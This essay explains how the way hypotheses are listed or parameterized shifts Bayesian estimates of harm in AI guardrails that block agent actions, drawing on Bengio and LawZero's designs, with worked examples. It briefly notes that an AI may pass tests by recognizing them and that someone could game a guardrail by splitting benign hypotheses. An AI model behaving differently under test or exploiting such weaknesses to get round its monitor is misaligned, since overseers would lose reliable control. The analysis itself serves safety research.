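# How Splitting or Reparameterizing Hypotheses Changes Estimates of the Probability of Harm

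## What is being estimated, and what does it mean to describe the same hypotheses differently?

In AI safety, a guardrail estimates the probability that an AI system's proposed action would cause some specified harm, and blocks the action if the estimate exceeds a limit. The estimate is hard to make because several accounts of the world usually fit the evidence, and they can disagree badly about what the action would do. The standard response is to average their harm probabilities, giving more weight to the accounts that the evidence supports more strongly. But the weights also depend on how someone lists the accounts, and two people can list the same accounts differently, which can change which actions the guardrail blocks. Philosophers and statisticians have argued about versions of this problem for more than a century.

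The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and LawZero, the nonprofit where he is scientific director, are researching such guardrails. In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio argues that tests before release are only spot checks. A failed test reveals a problem, but an AI may pass just because the testers did not think of the right case or because it recognized the test. A guardrail judges each action as it comes up. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes using a predictor to evaluate whether another AI system's actions, responses and history may cause harm, and to block them if so.

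### One update, with numbers

Suppose an AI agent asks permission to run a clean-up script on a company's server, and the harm to avoid is the permanent loss of customer records. The guardrail works with two hypotheses, "the backups work" and "the backups are corrupt". A hypothesis here means a complete candidate account of the world, one that assigns probabilities to observations and to harm. (Some papers say "theory" or "world model".)

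Each hypothesis starts with a prior, its weight before the evidence. Here both priors are 1/2. An engineer then tries to restore one old file from the backups and succeeds. Working backups would pass this test 90% of the time, and corrupt backups 30% of the time, since the damage may have missed that file. These figures are the likelihoods, the probabilities of the observed result under each hypothesis. Multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives 0.45 and 0.15, which add up to 0.60. Dividing each product by that total gives the posteriors, the weights after the evidence.

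| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Posterior | Harm probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The backups work | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.02 |
| The backups are corrupt | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

The last column holds the harm probability, which is the probability of the specified bad outcome given an action and one hypothesis. If the backups work, the script has a 2% chance of destroying records for good; if they are corrupt, 50%. The posterior average combines the last two columns. For an action a, evidence D and hypotheses h,

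P(harm | a, D) = Σ P(h | D) × P(harm | a, h),

where the sum runs over all the hypotheses. Here it comes to 0.75 × 0.02 + 0.25 × 0.50 = 0.14. With a limit of 0.20, the script runs.

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes using the highest harm probability among the hypotheses that are plausible enough instead. If "plausible enough" means a posterior of at least 0.10, both hypotheses qualify, the maximum is 0.50, and the guardrail blocks the script. The two rules can therefore lead to opposite decisions from the same table.

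LawZero's current design averages over hypotheses. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail that withholds an output if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm (the logarithm of p/(1 − p)) by more than a set amount, compared with staying silent. The harm probabilities in that comparison approximate a Bayesian posterior, the result of an update like the one above, but over an enormous space of possible explanations. Nobody can compute the sum over that space exactly, so the system can sample small sets of explanatory statements and average over those.

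### The committee

To explain why one might prefer the maximum harm probability to the average, Bengio and colleagues (2024) ask the reader to imagine a committee of wise people whose theories of the world all fit the available data equally well. One member has the correct theory, but nobody knows which. Averaging the members' harm probabilities amounts to a vote with equal weights. This works if the majority happens to agree with the correct member, but it can mislead if that member is in the minority.

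If nine members assign an action a 1% chance of causing harm and a tenth assigns it 90%, the average is 9.9%. A guardrail that blocks actions when the average exceeds 10% would approve the action, even if the tenth member is right and the action will very probably cause harm. The maximum, 90%, cannot be lower than the correct member's estimate, because the correct member is one of the ten.

If each of the ten members is equally likely to be right, the average of 9.9% is still the correct probability of harm given what the committee knows, and over many such committees harm would follow about one time in ten. But the average doesn't guarantee anything about the probability of harm under the true theory. The maximum does bound that probability, but it can be overcautious, because a single alarmed member can stop everything. The 2024 paper lists overcaution first among its open problems. It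 also drops the assumption that the members are equally wise. It uses the posterior to measure how plausible each theory is, gives less plausible theories less weight, and takes the maximum only over theories that pass a threshold. For suitable thresholds, this maximum still bounds the true harm probability with high probability.

The committee's membership is a given in this story. Suppose the tenth member brings a friend who holds exactly the same theory and also gets a vote. The average rises from 9.9% to about 17%, and the guardrail now blocks the action, even though the committee has learned nothing about the action and has only counted one theory twice.

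### Where equal weights come from

Unlike a group of people, a set of hypotheses has no natural count. The count matters under the classical rule for setting priors, which gives equal probability to alternatives when there is no known reason to favour one over another. The economist John Maynard Keynes named this rule the principle of indifference, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) notes that he was critical of it.

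*Problems for Probability*, by the philosopher of science Norton, retells one of Keynes's objections, which concerns the cover of a book that nobody has seen. If there is no reason to favour "red" or "not red", each gets a probability of 1/2. The same reasoning gives black 1/2 and blue 1/2, so the three probabilities add up to 3/2, more than the maximum of 1. This happens because each step divides the possibilities differently. Assigning equal probabilities only over the finest division of colours doesn't solve the problem, because any band of the spectrum can be split into narrower bands without end.

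The computer scientists Halpern and Koller, in *Representation Dependence in Probabilistic Inference*, give a version with finitely many cases. They ask how probable it is that an unknown object is colourful. If "colourful" is the only available term, there are two cases, and weighting them equally gives 1/2. If "colourful" is instead defined as "red or blue or green", and each colour is a separate yes-or-no question, there are eight combinations of answers. Seven of them count as colourful, so equal weights give 7/8, even though the person reasoning knows no more about the object than before.

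### Four ways to re-describe the hypotheses

Hypotheses can be re-described in several ways, four of which are distinguished below because they do not all affect a harm estimate in the same way.

Added copies are duplicates that each receive the full weight of the original. If "the backups work" and "the backups are corrupt" start with equal weight, someone might add a copy of the second, "the backup files are damaged", with the same weight. After normalization (rescaling the weights to add up to 1), each of the three entries has a prior of 1/3, so the total prior probability that the backups are corrupt rises from 1/2 to 2/3.

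This can happen unintentionally. In an experiment in the 2024 paper, an agent chooses among ten options, each with its own pattern of ten yes-or-no features, and a hidden string of ten bits determines which features yield a reward. The hypotheses are the 1,024 possible strings, with equal priors. In a footnote, Bengio and colleagues point out that different strings may stand for the same theory. For example, if two features always occur together, it makes no difference whether only the first or only the second yields a reward. Those two strings represent one theory, which therefore gets twice the prior of the theory that neither feature yields a reward.

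The 2026 design also has to handle duplicates. Its hypotheses are causal models written as programs, and many different programs can implement the same model. Some pairs of models also can't be distinguished by any data, such as one in which an object's mass in kilograms determines its mass in pounds and one in which its mass in pounds determines its mass in kilograms. Bengio and colleagues allow equivalent programs to be true together instead of treating them as rivals, which should avoid double counting wherever the system recognizes the equivalence. But they say that equivalence can be subtle and that the system has to learn it.

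Dividing the weight means splitting a hypothesis into pieces whose priors add up to the original prior. For example, "the backups are corrupt", with a prior of 1/2, becomes "the backups are corrupt and a coin in another city lands heads" and "the backups are corrupt and the coin lands tails", each with a prior of 1/4. The coin has nothing to do with the server, so both pieces make the same predictions about the test and about harm. The list of hypotheses is one entry longer, as it was with the added copy, but the weights are different.

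A refinement also divides the original hypothesis's weight, but the pieces make different predictions, and the original's prediction is their weighted average. Suppose "the backups are corrupt" splits evenly into a mild case, "last night's backup is corrupt", with a harm probability of 0.20, and a severe case, "every backup this year is corrupt", with 0.80. The restore test has a 30% chance of success under both, so its result doesn't favour either. The average harm probability is therefore 0.50, as in the table.

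Reparameterization means describing a continuous family of hypotheses by a different variable. A guardrail might consider every possible failure rate of the script, and its designer could write the family in terms of the rate or the rate's logarithm. The hypotheses are the same either way, but spreading the weight evenly over the rate is different from spreading it evenly over the logarithm. Norton illustrates this with visible light, which runs from about 400 to 700 nanometres in wavelength or from about 430 to 750 terahertz in frequency. Spreading the probability evenly over wavelength gives the band from 400 to 500 nanometres one third. The same band covers 600 to 750 terahertz, so an even spread over frequency gives it nearly half.

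### Should the wording matter?

The estimated probability of harm arguably shouldn't depend on how the hypotheses are described. Whether the script destroys the records depends on the script and the server, not on how the hypotheses are worded. A guardrail is faulty if it approves an action when the engineers measure in feet and blocks it when they measure in metres. People could also exploit this weakness. Someone who wanted an action approved could divide the harmless hypotheses into many specific ones and group the harmful ones into a few broad ones. Someone could also do this by accident.

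Halpern and Koller give the example of two agents that have different sensors and have not yet observed anything. One has sensors for temperature and motion, the other for colour and distance, so they divide up the world differently. Both can talk about how far away a tree is. If vocabulary alone can affect their conclusions, the two can disagree about the distance before either has looked, and each would have to change its mind if they swapped sensors. Halpern and Koller find this unreasonable, which seems right.

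In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues suggest similar tests of whether a trained predictor's answers stay the same under paraphrase and translation. Passing would be reassuring, but these tests vary the wording of statements in a question, so they would not directly show whether the prior over causal models gives extra weight to a model that happens to have many descriptions.

The counterargument is that people rarely choose their categories at random. An engineer who lists five ways for a backup to fail and one way for it to work may know that backups often fail. Merging the five failures into one entry with the same weight as the success would discard that knowledge. *From Statistical Knowledge Bases to Degrees of Belief* sets out this response, in which the choice of vocabulary encodes some of the reasoner's information, including a bias about how the world divides up. Halpern and Koller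 add that machine-learning researchers have long accepted that no one can learn effectively from evidence without some such bias. In their view, an inference method should give the same answers under any reasonable description of the problem, but not necessarily under every formally possible translation. They prove that complete invariance rules out most of what makes such a method useful. For example, replacing "colourful" with "red or blue or green" is a reasonable change of description, while replacing "red" with "sparrow" is not.

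It is then hard to say what counts as reasonable, as an example with two coins shows. Somebody reports that two coins are on display and asks how likely it is that exactly one shows heads. Listing the cases as no heads, one head and two heads suggests 1/3. Most people who have met such puzzles will split the middle case according to which coin shows heads and answer 1/2, which is right if somebody tossed the coins fairly and independently. But, as Norton observes, nobody said that. The coins may belong to a collector who wants visitors to see both sides, in which case the answer is close to 1. The longer list is better only for someone who knows about the tosses, and that knowledge is evidence about the coins. Without it, going from three cases to four only changes the wording and gives no reason to change the answer from 1/3 to 1/2.

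## When does re-describing the hypotheses change the averaged harm estimate?

The posterior average is a ratio of two sums. If w is a hypothesis's prior times its likelihood, and p is its harm probability, the average is

Σ w p / Σ w,

where both sums run over the whole list. A new description that leaves both sums alone also leaves the average alone, however long the list becomes.

### Dividing the weight

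Suppose someone splits a hypothesis with prior π, likelihood L and harm probability p into m pieces that all make the same predictions, with priors π₁, …, πₘ that add up to π. Together the pieces contribute π₁L + … + πₘL = πL to the denominator of the average and πLp to the numerator. The original hypothesis contributed the same amounts, so the average doesn't change. This holds for any number of pieces, whether or not their priors are equal. Someone could split "the backups are corrupt" according to the results of a thousand unrelated coin tosses, and the estimate would stay at 0.14.

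A refinement, where the pieces make different predictions, also leaves the average unchanged if the evidence was equally likely under each piece. If the restore test was equally likely to succeed under mild and severe corruption, the average is 0.75 × 0.02 + 0.125 × 0.20 + 0.125 × 0.80 = 0.14, as before. Suppose instead that the test succeeds 50% of the time if the corruption is mild and 10% of the time if it is severe. The overall chance of success under corruption is still 30%, so the posterior probability of corruption is still 0.25. But the successful test makes the mild case five times as probable as the severe one, so the probability of harm given corruption falls from 0.50 to 0.30, and the average falls to 0.09.

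Someone who had kept the single entry "the backups are corrupt", with its harm probability fixed at 0.50, would still get 0.14. The difference comes from an error in the shorter list, not from the split. If "corrupt" means an even mixture of mild and severe cases, the test result changes that mixture, so the 0.50 is out of date. Once it is corrected, the shorter list also gives 0.09.

Halpern and Koller prove a general version of this. In their terms, two priors correspond if every event in one description has the same probability as its translation in the other. If two reasoners start with corresponding priors and condition on the same observation, their posteriors also correspond. Comparing the priors is therefore enough to show that two descriptions will still agree after ordinary Bayesian updating.

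### Adding copies

Added copies do change the sums. Take two hypotheses that the evidence supports equally, one with a harm probability of 0.2 and a benign one with 0.001. The average is 0.1005. If the benign hypothesis appears n times on the list, each time with its full weight, the average becomes

(0.2 + 0.001n) / (1 + n).

| Entries for the benign hypothesis | Average harm probability | Decision with a limit of 0.05 |
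|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1005 | Block |
| 3 | 0.0508 | Block |
| 4 | 0.0408 | Permit |
| 9 | 0.0209 | Permit |
| 99 | 0.0030 | Permit |

Three superfluous entries are enough to reverse the decision. With ninety-nine entries, the estimate falls to about a thirtieth of its original value, even though there is no new information about the action.

The formula for unequal support is similar. If the copied hypothesis has posterior q and harm probability b, and the rest of the list has an average harm probability of a, then n entries give

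((1 − q)a + nqb) / ((1 − q) + nq).

Listing the hypothesis n times multiplies the odds in its favour by n, just as an observation would if it were n times as probable under that hypothesis as under the others. In the server example, working backups were three times as likely as corrupt ones to pass the restore test, so listing "the backups work" three times changes the estimate as much as a second, independent restore test that succeeds.

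If several hypotheses have copies, it matters which ones. Let nᵢ be the number of entries for hypothesis i, and use the original posterior to weight the hypotheses. The change in the average is then

Cov(n, p) / E(n),

the covariance between the number of entries and the harm probability, divided by the average number of entries. (The covariance is positive if the more harmful hypotheses tend to have more entries, and negative if they tend to have fewer.) So copying every hypothesis equally often does nothing. Copying also does nothing if all the hypotheses agree about the harm, and it can do most damage when they disagree widely, which is also when the guardrail's decision is hardest. Nobody has to be cheating for the covariance to differ from zero. Engineers who write down twelve ways for a system to fail and one entry for "everything works" will raise the estimate if they weight all thirteen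 entries equally.

### Equal weight for every item on a list

Someone who counts a hypothesis ninety-nine times has probably done it unintentionally, by adopting a rule that looks neutral, such as giving every item on the list equal weight.

Statisticians face this problem when they choose which measurements to use as predictors. With p possible predictors there are 2^p models, since each predictor is either in or out, and a simple rule gives each model a prior of 1/2^p. *On the Choice of Model Space Priors and Multiplicity Control* (2025) describes this prior as seemingly noninformative but warns that it can put substantial weight on large models. With ten predictors, for instance, only 56 of the 1,024 models use two or fewer, so the rule assigns a prior probability of about 5% to the claim that no more than two of the ten matter.

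When every model gets equal weight, duplicating a predictor raises the prior probability that the model includes it. *The Median Probability Model and Correlated Variables* (2018) considers a predictor that appears k times under different names, as temperature might if a data set recorded it in both Celsius and Fahrenheit. The prior probability that the model includes at least one version is 1 − 2^−k, which is 1/2 for a single version, 15/16 for four and 1,023/1,024 for ten. With a suitable prior on the coefficients, a model fits the data equally well whether it contains one version or all of them, so the extra models are copies of ones already in the set.

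In the paper's simplest case, the other predictors are uncorrelated with the duplicated one and with each other. Suppose there are 99 observations and the duplicated predictor has no relationship with the outcome in those data. The evidence against including it is then ten to one. If it appears once, its posterior probability of inclusion is 1/11, or about 9%. Recording it four times raises the prior odds in favour of including it to 15 to 1, which outweighs the evidence and raises the posterior probability to 60%, so the analysis would favour including it.

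Statisticians call this "dilution". *Scalable Bayesian model averaging through local information propagation* (2014) credits George with first noting the effect in 1999, and points out that models outside the duplicated group lose the weight that the group gains. This loss may be the more worrying part for a harm estimate, because a single distinctive hypothesis that predicts disaster can lose nearly all its weight even if the hypothesis itself is unchanged.

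Under the usual uniform prior, adding candidate models of any kind, not just duplicates, lowers the posterior of every model already on the list, including the best one. FitzGerald, Hämmerer and colleagues (2019) call this "model dilution" in *Bayesian inference over model-spaces increases the accuracy of model comparison*. They wanted to improve a method that estimates what share of a population uses each of several mental strategies. Before seeing any data, the method usually counts one imaginary participant for each strategy. In a study with 20 participants and ten strategies, a strategy that fits nobody therefore still gets a share of 1/30, and nine such strategies get 30% in total. With a hundred strategies, 99 of which fit nobody, those 99 get more than 80%.

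The same problem arises in climate forecasting, where scientists often take a simple average of the forecasts from different models, a practice called "model democracy". *Credible Discourse on Climate Policy* (2026) describes equal weighting as lacking a compelling foundation, and cites the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's statement that no universal, robust weighting method exists. Some models from different institutes also share components, according to *ClimateSet* (2023), which presents a collection of climate-model output for machine learning. For example, the Australian model ACCESS-CM2 uses the same atmospheric model as the HadGEM3 family. Some models have up to 97 simulation runs and others only one, so a system trained on all the runs without weights would learn mainly from the models with many runs. Pooling the runs of a 97-run model and a one-run model would give the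 first model 97/98 of the total weight.

Agreement between two climate models that share a component is some evidence, because the models aren't identical, but it is weaker than agreement between models that different teams built from scratch. Equal weights don't account for this difference.

### Maximum entropy over a vocabulary

The principle of maximum entropy is a more sophisticated rule with the same weakness. A reasoner who follows it chooses, from all the probability assignments that fit the available information, the one with the highest entropy, −Σ p log p. Entropy is higher when the probabilities are more spread out, so the aim is to assume as little as possible beyond what is known. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this rule generalizes the principle of indifference. With a finite list of possibilities and no other information, it makes them all equally probable.

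The number of possibilities depends on the vocabulary. The unknown object's probability of being colourful rose from 1/2 to 7/8 because naming three colours split the single "colourful" possibility into seven.

The same thing could happen to the guardrail on the server. If "corrupt" is a single yes-or-no term, the prior probability of corruption is 1/2. After a successful restore test, it falls to 0.25, and the averaged harm estimate is 0.14. Suppose another engineer defines "corrupt" as "disk fault or software fault or operator error", with a separate term for each, and all three kinds of corruption have the same consequences as before. Seven of the eight combinations now count as corrupt, so the prior is 7/8. After the same test, the probability of corruption is 0.70 and the average is 0.356. With a limit of 0.20, the guardrail would run the script under the first definition but block it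 under the second.

Jaeger (1998), in *Measure Selection*, gives an example in which the parts of a hypothesis are harder to notice and allow for than those of "colourful". If we know only that the probability of life on Mars is at most 0.9, maximum entropy sets it at 0.5. If we ask instead about "plant life or animal life", with the same upper limit, the answer is 0.75. Halpern and Koller give an example in which the two vocabularies look equally natural. The only information is that half of all birds fly. The terms "bird" and "flies" give four combinations, and equal weights on them already satisfy the information, so an unknown thing is a bird with probability 1/2. The terms "bird" and "flying bird" give only three possible combinations, because a flying bird has to be a bird. Two of the three are birds, so the probability is 2/3.

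Halpern and Koller trace all of this to the equal weights that maximum entropy implicitly starts from. Maximum entropy gives the same results as putting equal weights on all the combinations and then making the smallest adjustment that fits the information, where size is measured by relative entropy, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The adjustment doesn't depend on how the possibilities are described, so the effect of re-describing them must come from the equal weights. Maximum entropy therefore keeps the probabilities of the old possibilities unchanged whenever a new vocabulary divides each of them into the same number of new ones. For example, adding the irrelevant term "the coin in the other city lands heads" splits every possibility in two and leaves the old probabilities as they were.

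Some rules fail even that easy test. Jaeger discusses an alternative called centre of mass, which treats all the probability assignments that fit the information as equally likely and averages them. If a coin's probability of heads is somewhere between 0.6 and 0.9, this gives 0.75, which many people would find more reasonable than maximum entropy's 0.6. But the answer depends on which other terms are in the vocabulary. Adding one yes-or-no term, such as whether the coin is a quarter, lowers it to about 0.73. This small change is unjustified, because nobody has said anything about quarters.

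### Flat densities

A continuous family of hypotheses has no entries to count, so the usual "neutral" choice is a flat density, which gives equal weight to intervals of equal length. But the length of an interval depends on the variable used to describe the hypotheses. The standard illustration, which the Encyclopedia adapts from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, is a factory that makes cubes with sides of up to one foot. A flat density on side length gives a probability of 1/2 that the next cube's side is at most half a foot. Cubes that size or smaller have a face area of at most 1/4 of a square foot and a volume of at most 1/8 of a cubic foot, so a flat density on area gives the same event a probability of 1/4, and a flat density on volume gives it 1/8.

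If the density is flat on the k-th power of the side, the probability is (1/2)^k. A suitable positive k can therefore give any probability strictly between 0 and 1.

Now suppose that a guardrail's hypotheses are the possible rates at which a script destroys data, and that the rate x lies between 0.000001 and 0.1 per run. A flat density on the rate has its mean at the midpoint, 0.05. To spread the weight evenly over the logarithm instead, the density over x has to be proportional to 1/x. With a and b as the ends of the range, the mean is

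(b − a) / ln(b/a) = 0.099999 / 11.513 ≈ 0.0087.

An engineer might just as easily use runs per failure, which range from 10 to 1,000,000. A flat density over that variable gives a mean harm rate of about 0.0000115.

| Variable with a flat density | Density over the rate x | Weight on rates above 0.01 | Average harm probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures per run | constant | 90% | 0.05 |
| Logarithm of the rate | proportional to 1/x | 20% | 0.0087 |
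| Runs per failure | proportional to 1/x² | 0.009% | 0.0000115 |

The largest estimate is more than four thousand times the smallest, although all three use the same range of rates and no data. With a limit of 0.01, the guardrail would block the script under the first description and allow it under the other two.

Switching to a logarithmic scale for the rates is the continuous counterpart of adding copies. On that scale, the interval from 0.000001 to 0.00001 is as long as the interval from 0.01 to 0.1, although the second is ten thousand times as wide on the original scale. The factor 1/x corresponds to the number of entries. It is largest where the harm is smallest, so its covariance with the harm is negative and the average falls.

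The flat density on the logarithm is also sensitive to where the range begins. If the designer allows rates as low as one in a trillion, the average drops from 0.0087 to about 0.0039. Under the flat density on the rate, the average barely changes because those tiny rates get almost no weight.

### Is averaging to blame?

One could take all this as a case against averaging. I don't think that's quite right, and the proof about divided weight shows why.

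The average changed only when the total weight on some hypothesis changed, and in each example a rule for setting priors caused that change. Averaging can be defended on the grounds that the rule is at fault, because a prior carried over correctly to the new description always gives the same average.

The failure rates show what carrying a prior over involves. Suppose the designer starts with a flat density on the rate and then switches to the logarithm, u = ln x. The correct density over u isn't flat. It is e^u / (b − a), which rises steeply towards the high rates, because equal steps in u cover more and more of the original scale. The average harm probability is then

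∫ e^u × e^u / (b − a) du = (b² − a²) / (2(b − a)) = (a + b)/2,

which is 0.05, as before. The discrete cases work the same way. Someone who replaces "colourful" with three colours can keep 1/2 on "none of them" and share the other 1/2 among the seven remaining combinations. Someone who lists the benign hypothesis nine times can give each entry a ninth of its weight, which restores the average of 0.1005.

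Halpern and Koller regard this as ordinary practice when people have definite beliefs. A person with a particular distribution in mind for an object's location will write it differently in Cartesian and polar coordinates, but both versions express the same beliefs about where the object is.

The defence also explains why duplicates are sometimes harmless. In the experiment by Bengio and colleagues, some theories correspond to more than one of the 1,024 strings and so get extra prior weight. This weight is correct because the experiment draws the true string uniformly at random at the start of each episode, so a theory with two strings is true twice as often as a theory with one. Giving each distinct theory the same prior would introduce an error. Whether duplicates distort an estimate therefore depends on what the weights are supposed to represent, which can't be determined from the list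 of hypotheses alone.

Even when priors are carried over correctly, someone still has to choose the first description. A designer who starts with a flat density on the rate gets an average of 0.05 in every variable, while one who starts with a flat density on its logarithm gets 0.0087. Each designer is consistent, but their estimates differ by a factor of almost six. Halpern and Koller accept that their account of ordinary practice doesn't cover the choice of an "uninformed" prior, where there is no earlier belief to translate and the choice of description matters again.

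Fine, quoted in the Encyclopedia, argued in 1973 that people who are truly ignorant about a set of alternatives are also ignorant about its subdivisions and combinations, yet the principle of indifference gives different probabilities depending on which of these they apply it to. An equal assignment over side lengths is an unequal one over volumes, so defenders can reply that any unequal assignment would amount to claiming knowledge only after someone has fixed the alternatives. The philosopher Schwarz identifies the same problem in *Simplicity and indifference*. The principle requires equal priors for alternatives that are similar in a certain respect, and the tricky part is explaining which respect.

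To settle the choice of prior, the physicist E. T. Jaynes proposed that problems in which we have the same knowledge should get the same probabilities, which sometimes leaves only one acceptable prior. According to Jaeger, Paris and Vencovská fall back on the argument that the choice of terms carries information. This is plausible when an expert chose the terms with the question in mind, but much less so when they came from a database schema or from whichever engineer happened to write the list.

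Physics offers a reason to doubt that reflection alone can identify the right alternatives. When two particles are distributed over two states, the probability that each state holds one depends on how the arrangements are counted. If the particles count as distinguishable, there are four arrangements and the probability is 1/2. If swapping them makes no difference, there are three arrangements and it is 1/3. If they also can't share a state, only one arrangement is left and it is 1. According to the Encyclopedia, the second count applies to photons and the third to electrons, while the first, which looks the most natural, applies to no known particles. Physicists needed experiments to find out which count to use, because they could not have worked it out from the principle of indifference.

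In the server example, too, if past records show that one backup system in fifty is corrupt, the prior for corruption is 0.02, however many kinds of corruption anyone lists. The defence of averaging succeeds in such cases. If a designer has no such records and sets the prior by counting the listed hypotheses or assuming a uniform density, the defence only moves the dependence on description from the average to the prior, and the guardrail's decision still depends on how the hypotheses are described.

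According to the Encyclopedia, some critics of indifference propose representing ignorance by a range of probabilities, perhaps everything from 0 to 1, instead of a single prior. For the three flat densities on the failure rate, the averages range from 0.0000115 to 0.05. A guardrail with a limit of 0.01 would then need a further rule for ranges that extend both above and below the limit.

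## Does more evidence remove the difference?

More evidence removes the effect of listing a hypothesis several times when the hypotheses predict different observations and those observations keep coming. In that case, statisticians' common answer to worries about priors, that enough evidence will outweigh them, is correct, and a guardrail only needs more data. More evidence only partly removes the effect for harms that have never happened, and it does not remove the effect for hypotheses that agree about everything anyone has observed but disagree about harm.

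### Hypotheses that predict different observations

Including n copies of a hypothesis multiplies its odds by n. Evidence cancels this effect if it is n times as probable under the rival hypothesis, which is a log-likelihood advantage of ln n. The required advantage is 4.6 for 100 copies and 13.8 for a million, so offsetting ten thousand times as many copies takes only three times as much evidence.

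How long the evidence takes to arrive depends on how differently the hypotheses predict. Bengio and colleagues (2024) point out that each independent observation raises the log-odds of the true hypothesis against a rival by a fixed amount on average. This amount is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly the rival predicts the data. Suppose the backups are corrupt, and an engineer keeps repeating the restore test on randomly chosen files. With the same success rates as before (0.3 for corrupt backups, 0.9 for working ones), the average gain per test is

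0.3 ln(0.3/0.9) + 0.7 ln(0.7/0.1) ≈ 1.03.

On average, four or five tests therefore offset a hundred copies of "the backups work", and 13 or 14 offset a million.

Hypotheses about rare events are much harder to tell apart. Suppose a script destroys data once in 1,000 runs, and the copied hypothesis puts the rate at once in 2,000. Each run then adds only about 0.00019, on average, to the natural log of the likelihood ratio favoring the true rate. Offsetting a hundred copies takes about 24,000 runs, in which the script destroys data about 24 times.

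The general result, called posterior consistency, is that the posterior of the true hypothesis tends to 1 as evidence accumulates. In the version that Bengio and colleagues use, this happens with probability 1 if the observations are independent draws from one distribution and the list of hypotheses is countable (finite, or infinite but possible to number one by one). The true hypothesis must also be on the list with a prior above zero, and no two hypotheses may assign the same probabilities to the observations. Any positive prior is enough, so the evidence eventually overcomes any finite number of copies of a false hypothesis. But the result doesn't give the amount of evidence needed, which is larger when the list gives the true hypothesis a lower prior.

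This proof doesn't cover continuous families, but other theorems give similar convergence for smooth families with a finite number of parameters. For example, after 1,000 runs with 20 failures, the three flat densities on the script's failure rate give averages of 0.021, 0.020 and 0.019. These differ by at most about 10%, down from a factor of four thousand.

An agent's observations are usually not independent, because what it has seen affects what it does next. Without independence, Bengio and colleagues prove a weaker result. For any δ between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior of the true hypothesis never falls below δ times its prior. Adding copies of other hypotheses lowers that prior, which lowers the bound.

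They also show that the floor can't be raised in general, using an example in which the informative evidence runs out. Suppose the server's backups always pass a certain one-off test if they work and pass it 10% of the time if they're corrupt, and that every later observation is equally probable either way. If the backups are corrupt but happen to pass, the probability of corruption falls from 50% to 9%. If someone had listed "the backups work" nine times, the probability after the test would be 1.1% instead. No amount of later data reduces this difference, because none of it bears on whether the backups are corrupt.

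### Harms that have never happened

Suppose the 1,000 runs of the script had produced no failures instead of 20. The three flat densities would then give averages of about 0.0010, 0.00016 and 0.0000064, so the largest would still be more than 150 times the smallest. The averages would come close to agreeing only after a few million safe runs, and only because the range of possible rates stops at one in a million; if the range extended to zero, they might never agree.

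A family of priors based on roots shows this exactly. Suppose that harm occurs only if k independent safeguards all fail, and that each fails with the same unknown probability θ. The harm rate is then x = θ^k. One designer puts a flat prior on x. Another, who thinks about the safeguards, puts a flat prior on θ, which is the k-th root of x. Under the second prior, the probability that x is at most t is t^(1/k), so the density over x is proportional to x^(1/k − 1). This is a Beta(1/k, 1) distribution. (A Beta(a, b) distribution has a density proportional to x^(a − 1)(1 − x)^(b − 1) and a mean of a/(a + b).) Each safe trial multiplies the density by 1 − x. After n of them, the distribution is Beta(1/k, n + 1), and the average harm probability is

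(1/k) / (n + 1 + 1/k).

| Safe trials | Flat prior on the rate (k = 1) | Flat prior on its tenth root (k = 10) | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.091 | 0.41 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 0.083 | 0.0090 | 0.074 | 9.25 |
| 100 | 0.0098 | 0.00099 | 0.0088 | 9.91 |
| 10,000 | 0.00010 | 0.000010 | 0.00009 | 9.999 |

As safe trials accumulate, the gap between the two estimates shrinks towards zero, but their ratio grows towards k. Safe trials rule out high rates of harm and leave only rates close to zero, where the two priors differ most.

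One harm brings the ratio of the estimates closer to 1 than any number of safe trials does. With r harms in n trials, the average is (r + 1/k) / (n + 1 + 1/k). One harm in 100 trials reduces the ratio in the table from 9.9 to 1.8, and ten harms reduce it to 1.08.

Fudenberg, He and Imhof (2016), in *Bayesian Posteriors For Arbitrarily Rare Events*, prove a more general result. For a wide class of priors, the estimate is likely to be close to the true rate, in relative terms, once the expected number of events (the number of trials times the true rate) exceeds some constant, and no weaker condition on the number of trials is sufficient. With a flat prior, 2,000 expected events are enough to get within 10% of the true rate at least 90% of the time. According to *Improved control of Dirichlet location and scale near the boundary* (2024), the prior can strongly influence the result when the true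 probability is around 1/n or smaller, where n is the number of observations. Guardrails against serious harm are meant to keep the probability of harm in that range by preventing the events.

Engineers can estimate a system's failure probability by starting with a prior on the whole system or on each of its parts. Guarro (2014), in *Open Conceptual Questions in the Application of Uncertainty Analysis*, considers a system that fails if either of two components fails. In ten tests, one component fails once and the other never does. The system's average failure probability is 23.6% with flat priors on the components, but 16.7% with a flat prior on the system as a whole. Guarro explains that the two starting points differ because flat priors on the components imply a non-flat prior on the system. An analyst therefore can't claim complete ignorance about both the components and the system.

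*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses a new contrast agent, a substance that makes structures in the body easier to see on a scan. The old agent causes a serious reaction in about 0.15% of patients, and none of the first 167 patients given the new one has had such a reaction. A flat prior on the new agent's risk gives an average of 0.59%, about four times the old risk. Beta(0.5, 0.5), another prior that statisticians commonly describe as noninformative, gives 0.30%. A third prior, centred on the old agent's risk and with a 95% chance that the new risk is below 0.75%, gives 0.022%, about a seventh of the old risk. So whether the new agent looks more dangerous than the old one depends on the prior.

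They advise using what doctors already know, because both supposedly noninformative priors give a probability of 1/2 to the claim that the agent harms more than half of all patients, which nobody believes. This is good advice when there is an old agent to compare with, but a guardrail may have to judge an action unlike any in its records.

*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) takes a more cautious approach to the same problem. An assessor states only a partial belief, such as 80% confidence that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. The method then uses whichever prior fits this belief and gives the least confidence in the vehicle's safety. The assessor doesn't have to invent the rest of the prior, but the answer still depends on the partial belief.

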